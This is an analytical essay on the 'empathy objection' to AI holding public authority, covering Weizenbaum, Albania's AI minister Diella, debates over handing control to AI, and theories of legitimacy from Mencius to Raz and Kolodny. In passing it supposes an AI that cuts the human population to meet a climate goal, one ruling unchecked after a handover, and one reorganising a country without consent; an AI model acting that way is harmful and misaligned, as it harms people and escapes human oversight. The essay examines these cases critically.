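# Must an AI that governs be able to feel? The empathy objection to machine decision-makers

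## What is the empathy objection to AI decision-makers?

The empathy objection is the claim that a machine without feeling should not hold authority over people. It concerns what happens inside the machine, unlike other common arguments against giving artificial intelligence (AI) public power, which concern errors, hacking, or the lack of anyone to hold to account. People raise it about AI managers and rulers, and some judges have raised it about AI in their own courts. The usual reply is that human feeling is a poor guide to fairness, because people feel more for those who are near or similar to them, and that such feeling has helped cause atrocities.

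Route Fifty's *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea*, a commentary that The Conversation first ran in 2023, states the objection plainly. Its author had been relaxed for years about AI as an adviser but became alarmed at the prospect of AI with executive power. The commentary argues that such a system "entirely lacks emotion, which is crucial for decision-making", and so cannot gauge how an otherwise rational decision would affect people. In its main example, an AI with the power to act on climate change might begin by cutting the human population, since humans are the source of the pollution and the system has no human aversion to causing harm.

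The Advocates' *Hail the Hollow AI Caesar* makes a similar case against AI bosses, such as the avatar of Mark Zuckerberg that Meta is reportedly developing to guide its employees. The essay argues that AI lacks the empathy and ethical judgement that leadership requires, and that it does not care about you, however much it flatters you. It relies on the physicist Federico Faggin's view that unconscious matter can never produce consciousness. The objection needs only the much weaker premise that the systems now on offer for positions of power do not feel.

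### Weizenbaum's early form of the objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In 1966 he had created ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist in a patient's first interview. Angus (1979) recounts in *Wisdom and Machines* that Weizenbaum thought ELIZA solved a limited problem in handling language, but others took it for a general solution. Some users believed the program was intelligent. This reception disturbed him, and he wrote the book in response.

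The book's central distinction is between deciding and choosing, according to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary from the Social Science Research Council. Deciding is computation, which people can eventually program. Choosing comes from judgement, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. Weizenbaum argued that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom.

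In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may be correct. But he objects that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He saw the limits on what computers should do as an ethical question that no advance in engineering would settle.

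There is a tension in his position. The same passage concludes that because nobody *now* knows how to make a computer wise, nobody ought *now* to give it tasks that demand wisdom, which leaves open the possibility of giving those tasks to a wiser machine later. Yet Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him as saying that "some acts of thought" should be for humans only, however intelligent machines become, and reports that he held this view even while granting that a computer might one day develop a sense of itself. Progress in AI could answer him on the first reading but not on the second, and people who raise the empathy objection today often leave it unclear which they mean.

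Weizenbaum's description of computers is also dated. He described a computer's decision as the application of logic only, with a single possible outcome. That fits a 1970s program better than a large language model, which is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and which can give different answers to the same question. Berry still applies Weizenbaum's point to ChatGPT, whose output he considers a computed decision and not judgement in the human sense.

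### Emotional empathy, cognitive empathy and compassion

"Empathy" has several meanings, and the objection changes depending on which is meant. Emotional empathy is feeling something like what another person feels, because that person feels it. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels or thinks, without necessarily sharing it. Compassion, which psychologists also call empathic concern, is caring about another person's welfare and wanting to improve it, with or without sharing their feelings.

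Suppose a man misses the last train home and stands on the platform close to tears. A small child who sees his face and starts to cry too, without knowing what upset him or thinking of helping, feels emotional empathy. An unlicensed taxi driver who works out that he is desperate and triples the fare is using cognitive empathy, without any kindness. The station guard shows compassion. She stays in a good mood and cannot quite see why this train mattered so much, but she wants him to get home and rings round until she finds him a lift.

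A machine could lack the child's response and still have the driver's skill, since working out what someone feels does not obviously require feeling anything. Compassion is harder to settle because it depends on what caring about people involves. If caring just means reliably aiming at people's good, a machine might manage it. If it also requires a feeling of concern, a machine without feeling cannot have compassion, whatever it does for people. So "AI has no empathy" may be true in one sense and false in another, and a critic who doubts that a machine can work out what people feel has a different complaint from one who objects that it doesn't share their feelings.

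### Advising, deciding and governing

It also matters how much power the AI has. Take disability benefits as an example. An AI that *advises* reads a claim and suggests an answer, and an official decides. An AI that *decides single cases* grants or refuses claims, but humans write the rules and hear appeals. An AI that *governs* sets the rules and decides who counts as disabled, how much money goes to benefits and how much to roads, and who may appeal.

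A commentator in Route Fifty accepts AI as an adviser but objects to it as a decision-maker. On this view, an AI may diagnose from an X-ray, but the trouble starts when it can prescribe the treatment. The distinction is less firm in practice, because an official who approves every suggestion without reading the file has let the AI decide. Deciding cases and governing differ more than advising and deciding do. A machine that decides cases can do harm within rules that other people can change, while a machine that governs may control the means of changing them. So someone could consistently accept an AI that decides benefits claims and reject an AI legislature.

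### Three versions of the objection

Critics of AI rule tend to conflate three arguments. All three start from the premise that AI does not feel, but each depends on different additional premises to reach a conclusion.

The authority version concerns the right to rule.

1. A ruler has a right to rule people only if that ruler can feel for them.
2. An AI system cannot feel for anyone.
3. So no AI system has a right to rule people, however good its decisions are.

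Weizenbaum's remark about correct decisions on unacceptable bases fits this argument. No record of good performance could answer the argument, because none of its premises is about performance. Its success depends entirely on premise 1. That premise says "can" because requiring actual feeling for each person governed would disqualify human governments too. A finance minister, for example, feels nothing in particular for most of the millions of people whose taxes she sets.

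The judgement version concerns the ability to rule well.

1. Good government requires telling right from wrong in cases that no rule settles.
2. Nobody can do that reliably without emotion.
3. An AI system has no emotion.
4. So an AI system cannot govern well, and people should not let it govern.

Here premise 2 is an empirical claim about how minds work. Even if it is true of humans, it may not hold for a machine that reaches moral judgements in a different way. Human rulers also often misjudge things, so the argument still has to show that a machine with impaired moral judgement would be worse than the people it replaced.

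The restraint version is about what happens when nobody is in a position to stop the ruler.

1. Anyone who governs will sometimes be able to reach a goal by hurting people, with no law or superior in the way.
2. What holds a ruler back at such moments is caring about the people who would suffer.
3. Nothing in an AI system cares about anyone.
4. So nothing inside a governing AI would hold it back.

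This worry is separate from the one about judgement, because a ruler can know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. It is what people usually have in mind when they compare machines with psychopaths. The climate example is a poor illustration of it. People who ask an AI to end climate change don't want it to kill people, so an AI that proposed doing so would have misunderstood the request, and better cognitive empathy might cure that. The restraint version needs a harder case, in which the system understands exactly what people want and acts against it anyway. Premise 2 can also be challenged. Compassion restrains people, but so do principle, habit and fear of disgrace, and an engineer might build some equivalent of those three into a machine that feels nothing.

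### How empathy could matter

These arguments rest on different ideas of what empathy does for government. The authority version depends on the idea that empathy is part of what makes authority legitimate. Legitimate authority is the right to make binding decisions for others, not just the power to enforce them. On this view, a ruler without feeling lacks that right even if it governs well, just as an impostor who treats every patient well still has no licence to practise medicine.

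Empathy might instead be *a cause of good decisions*. An official who feels for a claimant may notice a hardship that the form has no box for, or hesitate before signing an order that would ruin someone. The judgement and restraint versions both treat empathy this way. Even if they are right about people, something other than empathy might have the same effect.

Or empathy might be *a sign that good decisions will follow*, whether or not it causes them. People look for warmth in a doctor or a candidate partly because, in their experience, warm people treat others decently. But that experience is of humans and may be a poor guide to machines. ELIZA's users thought the program understood them when it didn't. A machine's lack of feeling could equally mislead people into expecting bad decisions, and its past decisions would then be better evidence than its inner life.

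To find out which idea someone holds, we can ask them about two imaginary benefits offices that make the same decision in every case for twenty years. Kind people staff one office, and a machine that feels nothing runs the other. Someone who thinks the machine's claimants have still been wronged treats empathy as part of legitimacy, while someone who sees nothing to complain of treats it as a cause or a sign of good decisions. Someone who expects the decisions to differ in the twenty-first year, when a case arrives unlike any before it, is relying on the judgement or restraint version.

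Whether claimants would accept the machine is a separate question. Public acceptance means that people in fact regard a decision-maker as fair and obey it willingly. They may accept a ruler who has no right to rule, or reject one whose decisions are excellent.

### Why the question is practical in late 2026

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, put an AI system called Diella in his cabinet and gave it charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and works. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that Diella began as a chatbot that a state agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Rama told his party that decisions on tenders would leave the ministries and pass "into the hands of Diella", according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.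 He presented as a strength what the empathy objection counts as a defect. In remarks quoted by DESIblitz, he said that Diella has no personal interests and "no cousins", and that cousins are "a big issue in Albania".

Diella's legal position was weaker than the title of minister suggested. The presidential decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, Tirana Times (2025) reported, and a critic in European Western Balkans (2025) pointed out that Albanian law has no provision for an AI minister. The new parliament's session that month ended in shouting. An avatar in traditional costume had appeared on the chamber's screens and asked lawmakers to judge it by its function and not its origin, according to the German broadcaster DW.

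*Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Kalemi's (2026) report for the public broadcaster, still calls Diella "minister" on 17 November 2026, but its powers are modest. In early November, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi*, Rama was advertising its help to parents and grandparents with forms on the government's online portal. Under the government's procurement plan, set out in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella would keep a virtual file on every company and oversee technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. Work on the new system is only about to start, and humans are to keep making the decisions. Diella is therefore an adviser for now, with a supervisory role planned.

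Rama has changed his account to match. In a September 2026 speech to the United Nations, he said that "no machine carries democratic legitimacy" and that a named human must answer for every public decision, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026, in Albanian). This is an argument about accountability, and it would also apply to a machine with feelings. Diella has no relatives to favour, but the agency that developed it is under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

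A larger dispute is about handover, the deliberate transfer of control over society's main decisions from humans to AI. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, writes that the world is approaching a point where this could happen. Critics call planning for it "handoverism", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, describes a debate in which hardly anyone at the leading AI companies will defend it publicly. The news site Axios reported in November that many people at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting this, and the AI researcher Jan Leike also disavowed handover. Another researcher, Boaz Barak, wants humans to keep control with the help of AI systems that monitor other AI systems, but he admits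 that this would require limiting the pace of progress and that he knows no good way to do so.

Mowshowitz dislikes handover, but complains that its opponents have no better plan other than not building superintelligent AI at all. He also objects that "some decision-making power" is too vague to argue about, since anyone who lets an AI write software has already given some away. A handover differs from that, and from Diella, because no human official could overrule the AI. The restraint version of the empathy objection is therefore much stronger against a handover than against an AI minister whose decisions a prime minister must answer for.

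## Why might the right to govern depend on caring about the governed?

The authority version of the empathy objection depends on the premise that a ruler has a right to rule people only if the ruler can feel for them. Critics of AI usually assume this premise rather than argue for it, and many theories of authority don't include it. Four arguments could support it, starting from ancient Chinese advice to kings, the modern ethics of care, the difference between trust and reliance, and the idea that judges should be open to judgement themselves.

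### Mencius and the child at the well

Mencius (Mengzi), a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, travelled between warring states and advised their kings. In passage 2A6 of *The Book of Mencius*, he says that everyone has a "heart which cannot stand to see the suffering of others" (Charles Muller's translation). He says that the ancient kings governed with this heart, and that a king who did the same in his own day would find ruling the realm as easy as turning something in the palm of his hand.

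Mencius's evidence is a thought experiment in which someone suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. Anyone in that position, he says, would feel alarm and compassion. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Mengzi's Moral Psychology, Part 1* (2018) explains that Mencius rules out three selfish explanations: a wish for favour with the child's parents, a wish for fame among neighbours and friends, and dislike of the sound of the child's cries. Because the sight is sudden, there is no time to work out what one might gain, and a person who only wanted the cries to stop could walk away. Mencius claims only that everyone would feel something, not that everyone would save the child. He compares that feeling to a sprout, which needs cultivation before it becomes a virtue.

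The passage could describe where good rule comes from or set a condition on the right to rule. Its wording favours the first reading, since both translations present the kings' heart as a cause of how they governed. Muller has the kings running their government "with this" heart, and Brooks (2014), in *Mencius as a Public Philosopher*, translates that they had the heart "and so they had a government" to match. Mencius also says that anyone without compassion is not human, but that is a remark about human nature, not about who may rule.

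When Mencius discusses how a king loses the right to rule, he looks at the king's conduct. Asked whether a subject may kill his king, he answers that the tyrant Zhou had trampled on benevolence and was therefore just a man, not a king. He gets King Hui of Liang to agree that killing people by bad government is no different from killing them with a sword. The benevolent government he recommends to the same king consists of policies that a machine could carry out: sparing use of punishments, light taxes and deep ploughing, as *Mencius Sayings* translates them.

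Confucius came closer to the authority version of the objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Mencius quotes Confucius asking how he could bear to look at someone who lacks magnanimity in high office, or who feels no sorrow while overseeing mourning rites. He finds fault with the official regardless of the results. But an official who deserves contempt can still have a right to the office.

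Mencius better supports the restraint version of the objection, which is about what holds a ruler back when nobody can stop him. His example of the well rules out any reward, so the motive it shows would still work when nobody was watching. A king who spares his people only because he wants praise or fears revolt will stop once he has neither reason. An AI in full control after a handover would have even less to fear than a king.

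The best reply is that Mencius was writing about humans. A king without compassion still has his appetites, and Mencius complains to King Hui that there is fat meat in the royal kitchen while people starve in the countryside. A machine without compassion need not want meat, land or glory. It might still harm people in pursuit of some other goal, but to judge that danger we would need to know its goals and their limits, and we couldn't infer these from its lack of feeling.

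### Slote's test for just laws

The American philosopher Michael Slote treats care as part of justice itself. He works in the ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy that starts from relationships like that between a parent and child. Feminist writers such as Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed it in the 1980s. Slote also draws on David Hume and Adam Smith, and he thinks empathic concern can account for all of morality, including politics.

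Many philosophers doubt that care ethics can apply to politics. *Care Theory and Moral Law* (2020) lists several, including Jürgen Habermas and Brian Barry, who think it suits only private relations. Feminist scholars have replied that this view confines care to private life, and they have named policies that care would support. According to the same article, however, they had not shown how care could yield a full theory of institutions, with a framework for distributing basic rights and duties. Slote's test for laws, which works by analogy, is one attempt to fill this gap.

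1. An individual's act is right or wrong according to whether it expresses empathic concern for others or the opposite.
2. Laws and institutions are to a society what acts are to an individual.
3. So laws and institutions are just if they express empathic concern in enough of the people who create and maintain them.

To use this against AI, a critic has to strengthen "if" to "only if" and add that a machine has no empathic concern. Then no law a governing AI made could be just, even if caring people had passed a law with the same wording. The critic also has to link justice to authority, because most people think a legitimate parliament can pass an unjust law that still binds them. One possible link is that a lawmaker who can never make a just law has no claim to obedience.

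The idea that the right to govern depends on caring about the governed is most persuasive when people benefit by accident. Suppose a city builds a flood wall around a poor district solely to protect the bus depot there. The residents stay dry, but they may still feel wronged when they learn that nobody at city hall considered them. Citizens want to matter to the people who govern them, and good results alone don't show that they matter.

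One objection is that a law's effects on people may not match how much its makers cared about them. Otto von Bismarck gave German workers compulsory health insurance in 1883 largely to draw them away from the socialists, whose organisations he had outlawed five years earlier. Many of the Americans who campaigned for Prohibition cared deeply about the wives and children of drinkers, but the ban handed the alcohol trade to gangsters, and thousands of people died from bad liquor. Slote's test seems to favour Prohibition over Bismarck's insurance. Slote could reasonably reply that the test judges lawmakers' characters and that we should judge the effects separately, but a citizen deciding whether to accept a law may then care more about its effects.

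Cottingham, another philosopher, doubts that empathy decides even Slote's own examples. One compares rescuing a few trapped miners with an alternative that would save more lives in future. Slote says that an "empathic sense" can take in the future lives too. Cottingham objects that empathy with the trapped miners is overridden by a calculation of numbers, which looks like ordinary weighing of consequences. If he is right, the deciding step is arithmetic, which a machine can do. He also thinks that Slote's account of the rule against stealing, and of respect for people's autonomy, misses the value behind them.

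Even the strengthened test would leave AI a large role, because it takes into account those who maintain a law as well as those who create it. If an AI drafted a benefits law and a caring parliament adopted it, reviewed it and could repeal it, the law might well pass. The test would rule out only an AI that made laws without people to adopt or maintain them.

### Trust and reliance

A third argument goes through trust.

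1. A government is legitimate only if citizens can trust those who govern, and do not merely rely on them.
2. To trust someone is to count on that person's goodwill.
3. An AI system has no goodwill.
4. So no government by AI is legitimate.

Premise 2 comes from Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, which began much of the modern discussion of trust. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. Her example is a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers who go on buying there because they expect the new security guards to frighten off poisoners are relying on the shop. Customers who trust the shopkeeper count on him to want them unharmed, and not only to want their money. Baier adds that people can feel betrayed when their trust fails, but only disappointed if they merely relied. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, would have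 been disappointed but not betrayed if he had slept in one day.

Karen Jones, another philosopher, added in 1996 that we expect the person we trust to be "directly and favourably moved by the thought that we are counting on her" (quoted in Ryan, *In AI We Trust*, 2020).

Ryan applies this to machines. He was objecting to a European Commission expert group's claim that people should be able to trust AI technology itself. He divides theories of trust into three kinds. On a *rational* account, trust is a prediction that someone will do something, whatever the motive. On an *affective* account, trust means counting on someone's goodwill. On a *normative* account, it means expecting people to do what they ought to do and holding them responsible if they don't. AI can satisfy the rational account, but Ryan considers that reliance rather than trust. His example is a sexist employer who treats women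 well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff would be unwise to trust him, even though they can rely on him. AI fails the affective account because nothing matters to it, and the normative account because it cannot be held responsible.

Ryan allows people to trust the people and organisations behind AI, and he does not conclude that they should *distrust* AI itself. An Albanian could accept his argument and still trust Edi Rama's government to use Diella well. His argument also covers only narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. He describes a machine's emotional reactions as responses that somebody programmed in advance, which is a poor description of a large language model, but his main point, that such a system may feel nothing, doesn't depend on that description.

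Jones later changed her account in a way that helps the case for AI governing. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she argues that goodwill is not a separate requirement. A person is trustworthy towards you in some area of life if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that you are counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Friendship can make someone respond this way, but so can conscientiousness, so a doctor who dislikes her patients may qualify. Acting from fear or self-interest does not count. Someone who helps you out of fear is responding to the threat, and will stop when it goes away. Jones takes an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which a merchant and an army officer profit together from army funds until the officer's posting ends. The merchant then keeps the money and denies that they had any arrangement.

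An indifferent agent isn't trustworthy on this account either. But Jones's definition doesn't mention feeling. A machine that feels nothing might still treat people's dependence on it as a compelling reason to act, unless treating something as a reason requires feeling.

The case for wanting a government we can trust, and not just rely on, rests on discretion, an official's freedom to depart from a rule or fill it in for a particular case. Baier describes trust as letting someone else look after something we value, with some freedom in how they do it. Inspectors can check whether an official followed instructions, but nobody can write instructions for everything, and where there are none, citizens depend on what their rulers want. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that legislators, ministers and judges will always have significant discretion, however tightly the law binds them.

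Goodwill is not enough for trust either. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him. An AI that reorganised a country for its people's benefit, but without their agreement, would be untrustworthy for the same reason.

The best reply is that citizens should not want this sort of trust in officials. In *Finding Trust in Government*, Faulkner (2018) compares an official with a friend who has agreed to meet you in a café. You expect the friend to come *because* you are waiting. An official who acted because one particular citizen was relying on her would be corrupt, since she ought to respond to the facts of the case, and that citizen's reliance is not one of them. Trust in officials should therefore be predictive, a well-grounded belief that they will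 do their jobs. Faulkner still thinks that democracy needs trust, including a general readiness among citizens to trust one another.

His argument succeeds against favouritism, but it doesn't show that goodwill is out of place in government. An official can wish all claimants well without favouring any of them. He does show that citizens can reasonably deal with an office based on its record and the checks on it, as most people already do with a tax authority.

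Checking may even be easier with a machine. People often resent surveillance because it shows distrust, as when a shopkeeper turns a camera on the friend minding the till. Faulkner cites a study by John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai in which new quality standards at an Australian nursing home undermined the care they were meant to secure. A machine that feels nothing would not resent being checked. But the checkers must be independent. Outside inspectors can check a benefits office whether humans or machines run it. If an AI controlled the inspectors, the courts and the police, citizens could not enforce its reliability and would have to count on its motives. The trust argument is therefore weak against an AI that decides benefits claims and much stronger against a handover of power to AI.

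### Being open to the same judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson wanted a defence of human judges that would survive progress in AI. They think the common argument that humans catch errors machines miss is plausible for now but will "wear thin" as the technology improves. They propose instead a principle they call *role-reversibility*, which holds that in a democracy, those who make decisions about others should be open to such decisions themselves, so that judge and judged could in principle change places.

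Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day be tried for theft herself, with that neighbour on the jury. She therefore judges with the thought "there but for the grace of God go I", and citizens who judge one another on these terms are ruling themselves. The argument needs three premises: democratic citizens are equals, equals may judge one another only if they could swap roles, and a machine cannot swap roles with a human defendant. The argument also extends to legislators, who must live under the laws they pass.

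Of the four arguments, this one fits the authority version best, because it doesn't depend on how good the decisions are. If one small class tried everyone else and no court could ever try its members, the others could reasonably object even if every verdict was correct. The same objection would apply to AI judges, because they would try people and no court could ever try them.

Role-reversibility, however, requires shared vulnerability rather than empathy, and someone can have either without the other. A magistrate who has never pitied anyone can still go to prison for taking a bribe, while a compassionate king whom the law exempts from prosecution cannot. Like that king, an AI that could never be a defendant would lack this vulnerability, even if it felt deeply for defendants.

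Vulnerability may require a different kind of feeling, the capacity to be hurt rather than the capacity to feel for others. A Jotwell review of the article points out that a robot judge cannot experience punishment as a human does. (Jotwell is an online journal about legal scholarship.) If a machine could not suffer or lose anything it valued, a prison sentence would mean nothing to it.

Human judges only partly meet this standard. They can face trial for theft or murder, but an immigration judge who is a citizen cannot be deported, a youth court judge can no longer be tried as a child, and a judge with a secure salary is unlikely to be evicted over unpaid rent. Many countries also protect judges from lawsuits over their rulings. Much of existing justice fails the test if role-reversibility requires a real chance of changing places. Nearly all judges pass if the law in general only has to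 apply to them, but a person facing deportation may then still have a judge who is not at risk of it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson chose the jury, where their idea works best because jurors come from the public and return to it after the trial.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is valuable as a means to other ends. Human judges may need it to achieve those ends, but AI judges might achieve them in another way. For example, if the aim is to prevent penalties that no judge would accept for himself, citizens who are subject to those penalties could set the limits, and an AI could apply them. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi still opposes AI judges, but on the separate ground that they lack proper rationales for their decisions.

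Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy is impossible to automate, even in principle. But if role-reversibility matters because it leads to mercy, it is a means to an end, as Ebrahimi Afrouzi says. Mercy does not obviously require vulnerability either, since Jews, Christians and Muslims call God merciful even though nobody can put God on trial.

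Brennan-Marquez's more recent claim is weaker. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a February 2026 lecture in which he argued that mercy is undeserved by definition and that legal rules cannot fully explain it. He concluded that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice, which leaves open the possibility that mercy could be automated.

### Which machines the arguments exclude

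The claim that mercy is impossible to automate is the only one that would exclude every possible AI, and only if the right to rule requires the capacity for mercy. Role-reversibility on its own could allow some AI judges, since Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. But trying robots would not by itself put a robot in a human defendant's place. Ten years in prison takes away a large part of a human life, while an AI that did not age and could run as several copies might lose very little. The role-reversibility argument would therefore exclude almost any AI that people are likely to build, including one with deep feelings for the people it judged.

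The other three arguments exclude only machines that lack a particular capacity. An AI with empathic concern could pass Slote's test. A machine would need to feel goodwill to satisfy Ryan's affective account of trust, and to be responsible for its actions to satisfy his normative account. Jones's later account is less demanding, and a machine without feeling might satisfy it. If Mencius's argument is about the source of good government, it excludes an AI only when nothing else in the machine can do for its subjects what compassion did for those of the ancient kings.

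## Can authority be legitimate without feeling?

Many of the best-known accounts of political authority do not make legitimacy depend on what a ruler feels. On some, a ruler's feelings are a danger to the people he rules, and on others, kindness cannot make up for a lack of equality or self-rule. These views count against the authority version of the empathy objection, but they don't all favour AI, since a machine could fail their tests for reasons unrelated to feeling.

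### Aristotle on law and desire

In *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether a city does better under the best man or the best laws. Setting out the case against kings, he writes that anyone who puts a man in charge "adds an element of the beast", since passion corrupts even the best rulers, whereas law is "reason unaffected by desire" (Benjamin Jowett's translation). He also compares magistrates with doctors. A doctor only cures the patient and takes his fee, so he has no motive to break the rules of medicine for a friend, but magistrates often act from spite or favouritism. Doctors who fall ill call in other doctors because they don't trust their judgement of their own case.

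How strongly this argument counts against compassion depends partly on the translation. Jowett has "passion" where Bolland's 1877 version has "anger". Compassion is neither anger nor appetite, so the argument applies to it only if it also leads officials to favour some people over others.

Aristotle's argument supports AI rulers less than it first seems to. A law stays the same until someone changes it, and it can bind the people who made it. An AI that governed would make and change the laws itself, and a system that pursues goals has something in place of desire even if it feels nothing. The argument better suits an AI that applies laws people have made, though Aristotle recognized that general rules cannot cover every case.

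Elsewhere in the same book, Aristotle says that if someone surpassed everyone else in virtue and political ability, he would be like a god among men, and the others should gladly obey him. Supporters of handover might prefer this passage, but a machine without feeling would not qualify, because virtue in Aristotle's ethics includes feeling anger, pity and other emotions at the right times and to the right degree.

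### Weber on the impersonal official

The German sociologist Max Weber thought a modern bureaucracy came closer to its ideal the more completely it kept love, hatred and other personal feelings out of official business. In *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920, the ideal official works *sine ira et studio*, a phrase from the Roman historian Tacitus that means "without anger or partiality".

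He was comparing it with earlier governments that a lord ran like his own household. Under such a lord, a subject received a licence or a pardon as a favour, and might lose it when his mood changed. A modern official has fixed powers, follows general rules and keeps written records. Citizens owe obedience to the rules rather than to the official personally, and he can demand nothing outside his powers. People in the same situation can expect the same treatment and plan around it. A street trader who brings the right papers can renew her licence whether or not the official likes her.

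Weber also saw that formal equality does little for people without property, who often want officials to take account of their hardship. And he did not want officials of this kind to lead a country. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he said that an official whose objections have failed should carry out an order as if he agreed with it, whereas a political leader must take a stand and answer for it personally. He thought a leader needs passion, by which he meant devotion to a cause, not sympathy with citizens.

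Weber's account therefore suits an AI that decides single cases better than one that governs. A machine might pursue a cause without feeling anything, but it is harder to see how it could resign in disgrace. Even an AI official would have to treat like cases alike, and a lack of feeling doesn't guarantee that. A large language model fails Weber's test if it gives two identical applicants different answers, just as a clerk fails it by letting dislike of an applicant affect the decision.

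Weber also divided legitimate rule into traditional, charismatic and legal forms, but he was describing why people *believe* they should obey, not what gives a ruler the right to rule.

### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives a better account of the right itself. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that authorities exist to serve the people under them. According to his *normal justification thesis*, a person normally has authority over someone else if she would likely act better on the reasons that already apply to her by accepting his directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

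Raz adds a *dependence thesis*, that authorities should base their directives on those same reasons, and a *pre-emption thesis*, that a directive replaces some of the subject's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. Suppose a guide leading a walker across a glacier tells her to rope up. He bases the order on her own aim of reaching the hut alive. If she obeys only when the snow looks dangerous to her, she loses the benefit of having a guide, because she cannot tell which snow is dangerous. The guide may care nothing for her, but that affects his authority only if it makes his directions worse.

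Better results don't always make authority legitimate. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz adds an *independence condition*: acting on the right reasons must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. The guide has authority over the route but not over whether a climber should give up her job to climb mountains. A matchmaking program might choose spouses better than people do, but most people would still want to choose their own.

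On this account, authority can vary by person and by question. A government may have authority over most people about which medicines are safe, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than its advisers. An AI could likewise have authority over some people on some questions. Raz also requires that people be able to find out whether an authority meets his conditions, so an AI whose superior judgement nobody could check would not bind them. And he argued that a binding directive must at least be presented as *someone's* view of what people should do. That may require an AI to have views of its own, or an official to adopt its decisions, but neither would need to feel anything.

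Some philosophers think Raz makes authority too easy to acquire. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian may know what you should eat, but she still cannot order you to eat it. Raz's independence condition can explain this case, because choosing your own food matters more than choosing correctly. It is less clear that the condition can handle taxes, where getting the answer right matters a great deal but citizens still want to know who put the expert in charge.

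### The objection to rule by superiors

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, argues in two articles titled *Rule Over None* (2014) and a book, *The Pecking Order* (2023), that people have a complaint against being *inferior* to others, meaning subject to someone's greater power or authority without an equal standing to offset it. In his view, democracy answers this complaint by giving each citizen an equal opportunity to influence political decisions, so that no citizen is above any other. Democracy would be valuable for this reason even if an unelected elite made slightly better decisions.

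Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers, who define freedom as not being at another's mercy, use the example of a slave with a kind master. The master never beats him and grants whatever he asks, but the slave still lives by his master's permission. Greater kindness might make his life more pleasant without changing his position. Aristotle reports a much older view that equals should take turns ruling and obeying rather than have a permanent ruler.

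A machine may not count as a superior in the relevant sense, because Kolodny is concerned with inferiority to other natural persons, meaning individual humans rather than organisations. If people control the AI, his objection applies to them. A company that could rewrite a governing AI's instructions would stand above everyone else and rule through the AI. If nobody controls the AI and it is only a mechanism, everyone is equally subject to it, as they are to the weather. That may be a terrible way to live, but it doesn't make any citizen inferior to another.

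The egalitarian objection to rule by an AI becomes stronger if the AI is enough like a person to count as someone, and feelings would make it more like a person. An AI that grieved over its subjects' misfortunes would look more like a kind master and less like an impersonal force such as the weather, so giving it empathy could strengthen the objection.

### A case: the AI housing agency

Suppose a city has 600 public flats to let each year and 9,000 households on the waiting list. Its elected council has decided that households in the greatest need come first. Audits show that human officials put one household in five in the wrong place on the list, while an AI agency that feels nothing for anyone misplaces one in twenty.

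| Account | Is the agency's authority acceptable? | Would adding empathy change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Yes, for applying the council's law, with people to decide cases it did not foresee | Only for the worse, if the agency began to favour some applicants |
| Weber | Yes, if it follows public rules and treats like cases alike | Only for the worse, for the same reason |
| Raz | Yes, on who needs a flat most, if people can check its accuracy | Only if it made the ranking more or less accurate |
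| Kolodny | Yes, while citizens control it as equals through the council | No |

Raz's verdict needs the most explanation because his account bases authority on reasons that already apply to the applicants. A family in a damp flat has a reason to want a dry one, but it also has a reason to let a family sleeping in a car go first. The first family can't easily compare the two cases, so it acts on both reasons better by accepting the agency's list than by pressing its own claim. The agency still has no authority to make a widow leave the street where her sister lives, so she can turn the flat down.

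The agency's accuracy also depends on the council's choice of policy. The council might have given points for ten years' residence, which would put some long-standing locals ahead of newcomers in greater need. Audits can measure how well the agency applies either policy, but the council cannot use them to decide which policy to choose. Even if one choice is correct, citizens may reasonably want to make it themselves, so Raz's independence condition could leave it to them.

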